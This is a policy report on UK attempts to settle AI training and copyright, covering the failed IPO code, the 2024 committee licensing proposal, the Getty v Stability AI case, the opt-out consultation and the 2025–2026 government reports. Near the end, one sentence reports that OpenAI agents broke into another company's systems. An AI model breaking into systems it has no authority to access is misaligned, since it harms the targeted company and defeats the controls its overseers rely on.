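Wolters Kluwer's article attributes the code's collapse to the way the IPO ran the process. The IPO made no public call for members. It invited Stability AI and Getty, which had not answered its 2021 consultation, but it was unclear whether anyone spoke for creators who use open licences such as Creative Commons. UK Research and Innovation was there to represent academics, but little is known about how it gathered their views. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, streamed four listening sessions to nearly 4,000 viewers in 2023 and received more than 10,000 responses to its consultation.

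The government defended the secrecy after the talks failed. When asked to publish the minutes, a minister replied that the terms of reference ruled out summary notes so that members could speak candidly (Parallel Parliament republished the answer). The minister also cited commercial confidentiality and said the government was still considering the policy.

The argument about candour is serious. A firm that puts its chance of losing at 30% may admit this in a private meeting, but it will not in public while a rights holder is suing it. The American comparison is also imperfect, because the Copyright Office was collecting opinions while the IPO was trying to broker a deal. Public sessions would probably not have brought the two sides' views of the law closer.

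The defence is weaker for the period after the collapse. The IPO could have published the draft, or a list of the points still in dispute, without saying who had argued what. Parliament could then have checked Donelan's claim that the two sides had found common ground on transparency, and the ministers who took over the talks would have had a public starting point.

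## The committee's 2024 licensing proposal and what governments did

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made its own copyright proposal less than four months after the code of practice failed. It agreed its final report on 23 May 2024, the day after Rishi Sunak called a general election, and addressed its recommendations to whichever party won.

### The proposal

UK Parliament published the final report five days later. Most of paragraphs 181 to 184 cover the complaints about scraping and the failure of the code. The committee added that lawsuits were multiplying, citing the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It also noted the government's new plan to concentrate on transparency from developers and proper attribution of AI outputs, though neither measure would itself provide any payment to rights holders.

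The committee concluded in paragraph 185 that the status quo let developers "potentially benefit from the unlimited, free use of copyrighted material" while talks were stalled. Delay benefits companies that have already copied the material they need. Rights holders who don't want to wait have to sue, which few individual artists can afford.

In paragraph 186, the committee said the government should make sure the talks ended in a workable agreement on the use of copyright works "to train and run AI models". It thought developers would inevitably have to pay a settlement for past infringements, and the two sides would have to negotiate a licensing framework for future use and would probably need a new authority to put the agreement into practice. If a voluntary approach failed, the committee said, the government should work with its international partners to enforce an agreement.

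If the talks failed, there would be no agreement to enforce, so the government would have to write the terms itself, including the price. The committee did not say how the government should do this. It also set no deadline for the talks, although it had just complained that they were stalled.

The scope of the licences is also unclear. The heading above the six paragraphs mentions only training, but the recommendation also covers running models. The difference could be worth a lot of money to a newspaper, because a chatbot that looks up current news to answer a question may copy an article long after its training has finished, and the publisher could ask for a fee each time.

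The committee had heard nine more witnesses since the interim report, but the copyright paragraphs cite only one piece of oral evidence, on the creative industries' hopes for a deal, which the interim report had already covered. They cite no developer on what it would pay and no licensing body on how an authority might work. The code's failure was a good reason to ask for firmer action, but it did not show that this plan would succeed.

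### Payment for past copying

The committee called for a settlement of "past infringements", which presumed that AI developers had infringed copyright. No UK court had decided whether they had. Whatever ministers had said about the existing law, developers could still argue in court that an exception covered their copying, or that they had done it abroad, where UK copyright does not apply. The committee could have written "alleged infringements" instead, since companies often settle claims without admitting liability.

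It also left open how to divide the money. Suppose developers paid £100m for 500 million works, or 20p each. A photographer with 3,000 pictures in the training data would receive £600, and a newspaper with two million articles would receive £400,000. The newspaper might object that a long investigation is worth more than a snapshot. An actor who had signed away the rights in a recording might get nothing, unless the settlement provided separately for performers.

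In England, a copyright owner normally has six years to sue for infringement, so the oldest claims gradually expire while owners wait for a settlement.

### What the Getty case decided

Getty Images' claim against Stability AI left open whether training infringes UK copyright, a question rights holders had hoped it would settle. Getty withdrew that part of its case during the trial. It accepted that there was no evidence that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette*. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later had her order state that the court had not ruled on the point, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Her judgment of 4 November 2025 therefore does not establish whether training without a licence is lawful in the UK.

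Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies, such as a crate of pirated books, rather than making them. Getty had to show that Stability had imported or distributed an "article" that it knew, or had reason to believe, was an "infringing copy" (Popple and Acton, 2026). UK law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this rule covered Stable Diffusion, wherever Stability had trained it.

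The judge rejected the claim. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that the model's weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. Getty had not claimed that they did, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. Getty won limited findings of trade mark infringement, but these do not help most authors or musicians.

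In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she thought could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). Such judgments usually come weeks or months after the hearing.

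The appeal matters to the committee's proposal because so much training takes place abroad. Under the High Court's ruling, a company can copy British photographs overseas without permission and then offer the model for download in the UK, as long as the model stores none of them. If Getty wins, the photographers may have a claim against that company and a stronger position in settlement talks, though they would still have to prove what the company knew. A company that kept its model on foreign servers and sold access over the internet could also argue that it had imported nothing. The Court of Appeal will not decide whether training in the UK needs a licence.

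### Who could refuse a licence

The committee proposed that the government enforce licensing but did not specify whether developers or rights holders would be compelled. The government could require developers to get licences, which rights holders want, or require rights holders to grant them at a set price, which UK Music had rejected in 2023.

Letting owners refuse leaves the problem of tracing them all, while a compulsory licence makes a novelist who objects to AI accept a fee for something she never wanted to sell. Extended collective licensing, which UK law has allowed since 2014, is a compromise in which the government authorises a licensing body to cover owners who have not joined it, unless they opt out. This deals with owners who are hard to find, but it works only where the body already represents many owners of that kind of work.

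Under either system, the new authority would have to identify the owners, set or approve prices, collect and distribute the money, and hear complaints. Collecting societies already license music and distribute the fees, and the Copyright Tribunal settles disputes over the terms of collective licences. The authority would also need a new power to inspect developers' training records, because otherwise it would have to rely on each company's account of what it had copied.

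Developers object to paying at all. They argue that a model learns from works rather than copying them. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered this argument in its March 2026 report on copyright. Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright* notes that the peers were not persuaded by it, or by the claim that current UK law is uncertain. The technology industry also argued that a new exception for commercial mining would greatly expand the UK's AI sector, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse* (2026). On this view, a licence fee would have the opposite effect.

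Rights holders reply that developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and should pay for data as well. They can also point to the licences that some AI companies have already bought. The peers sided with them, calling it a "poor bet" to weaken copyright for the sake of AI, and warned that an exception would stall the new licensing market.

The rights holders have the better answer on learning, because a developer normally has to copy a work before a model can learn from it. The developers' economic argument is harder to dismiss, because a duty to buy licences in the UK would not have applied to Stability's training of Stable Diffusion. But that training also shows that a company can train a model abroad for the British market under the present rules. A copyright exception would bring such training to the UK only if copyright, rather than electricity costs or chip supply, were the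 main thing keeping it away.

### The opt-out plan and the 2025 Act

Copyright Agency's *UK Parliamentary report urges copyright licensing framework for AI* (2024) noted that the government had two months to reply to the committee. But Labour won the election in July, and UK Parliament dates the government's formal response, HC 591, to 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. Ministers had already opened a consultation on copyright and AI in December 2024, and their preferred option differed from the committee's recommendation.

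The table compares the options, as the UK Government later described them, with the committee's plan.

| Option | Commercial AI training in the UK | Effect on the committee's plan |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Developers need a licence unless an existing exception applies. | Licensing depends on private deals and lawsuits. |
| 1. Stronger copyright | Developers must have a licence. | This is the closest match, but it does not in itself create an authority or pay for past copying. |
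| 2. Broad exception | Developers can copy without a licence. | There is little left to license. |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | Developers can copy unless the rights holder has opted out. | Only rights holders who opt out have anything to sell. |

The opt-out was meant as a compromise. Developers would no longer have to trace the owner of every web page, and owners could still refuse to let their work be used. It resembled the EU rule and was milder than the exception proposed in 2022.

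Rights holders would have had difficulty making refusals work. A press photographer who sells a picture to 40 news sites can put a notice on her own website, but she does not control the copies on the other sites, and a developer that collects the picture from one of them may never see her notice. Opting out also does not affect models that companies have already trained. The committee had wanted developers to pay for that earlier copying, whereas this plan would have required rights holders to act to keep control of their work in future.

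The UK Government reported 11,520 responses to the consultation, about 130 times as many as the IPO had received in 2021–22. While officials were reading them, peers voted repeatedly to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill so that AI companies would have to disclose the copyright works they had used. The government used its Commons majority to remove the requirement each time.

The compromise was sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law in June and placed duties on ministers but not on developers. Section 135 required the government to publish an economic impact assessment, and section 136 required a report on transparency, licensing, technical standards and enforcement, including for AI systems developed abroad. Both documents were due by 18 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*.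 Section 137 required a progress statement in the meantime.

In July 2025 ministers also set up new working groups of creative and AI companies, restarting talks that the committee had asked the government more than a year earlier to conclude. There was now a date for the government's report, but still none for an agreement.

### The March 2026 report and the work that followed

The science and culture secretaries had told the Lords committee in advance that they would not announce a final position in March. In its report of 18 March, the government no longer preferred the opt-out but did not choose another option. It accepted that the most advanced models need billions of inputs, many of them copyright works, and that what the models produce may compete with the people who made those works. HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* found little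 in the government's report as concrete as the peers' recommendations of the week before.

Those recommendations went further than the MPs' 2024 proposal in some ways. The peers wanted the government to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and to make developers disclose their training data. The disclosures should be more detailed than the summaries EU law requires, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). The peers also wanted a final decision within 12 months, by March 2027. The government had stopped preferring the opt-out but had not ruled it out, so a later minister could return to it. Its reply to the peers in May contained no major announcement, according to Wiggin's *AI, copyright and the creative industries*.

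The government explained its plans more fully in August, when it had to answer a petition with more than 10,000 signatures. The petition, Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. The government replied that it would consider such a duty as part of its review of how creators can control the use of their work online. It was also setting up a working group for small creative organisations and monitoring the licensing market. It would change copyright law only if it was confident that the changes would work and would support both industries and the wider economy.

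The government's list is far from the committee's proposal, with no settlement for past copying and no licensing authority. The committee wanted ministers to broker a licensing framework and enforce it if necessary, but ministers are watching what private companies agree instead. There is a case for this approach, since a price fixed by law in 2024 might have been badly wrong, and real deals give the government better evidence of what data is worth. However, those deals mostly show what large publishers can get. The new working group may help smaller creators, but it can't give them the bargaining power of a big record label.

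Changes in government made progress harder to follow. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, science to an enlarged business department, and online safety to an enlarged culture department. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the new structure, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not mention copyright. The business department answered the petition, but its answer did not settle which department was in charge of copyright.

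Dame Caroline Dinenage, who still chaired the culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, on 13 October to ask which minister was responsible and what had happened to the work promised in March (House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked when the government would begin the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance. She also asked whether a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would publish its interim report that autumn as expected, and when the review of creators' control would appear. She requested answers by 30 October.

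The science committee lost most of its formal remit in the same reorganisation. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that it would become the Science and Technology Committee again, formally responsible only for the Government Office for Science, the office of the chief scientific adviser. The committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, had written to the AI minister on 4 September. Her letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), concerned OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems, and a possible conflict of interest at a public research agency, but it did not raise copyright.

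Responsibility for scrutinising the enlarged business department passed to another committee, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 18 November it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report of a long inquiry into AI. The committee identified ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including access to unreleased models and protection for whistleblowers, but none concerns copyright.
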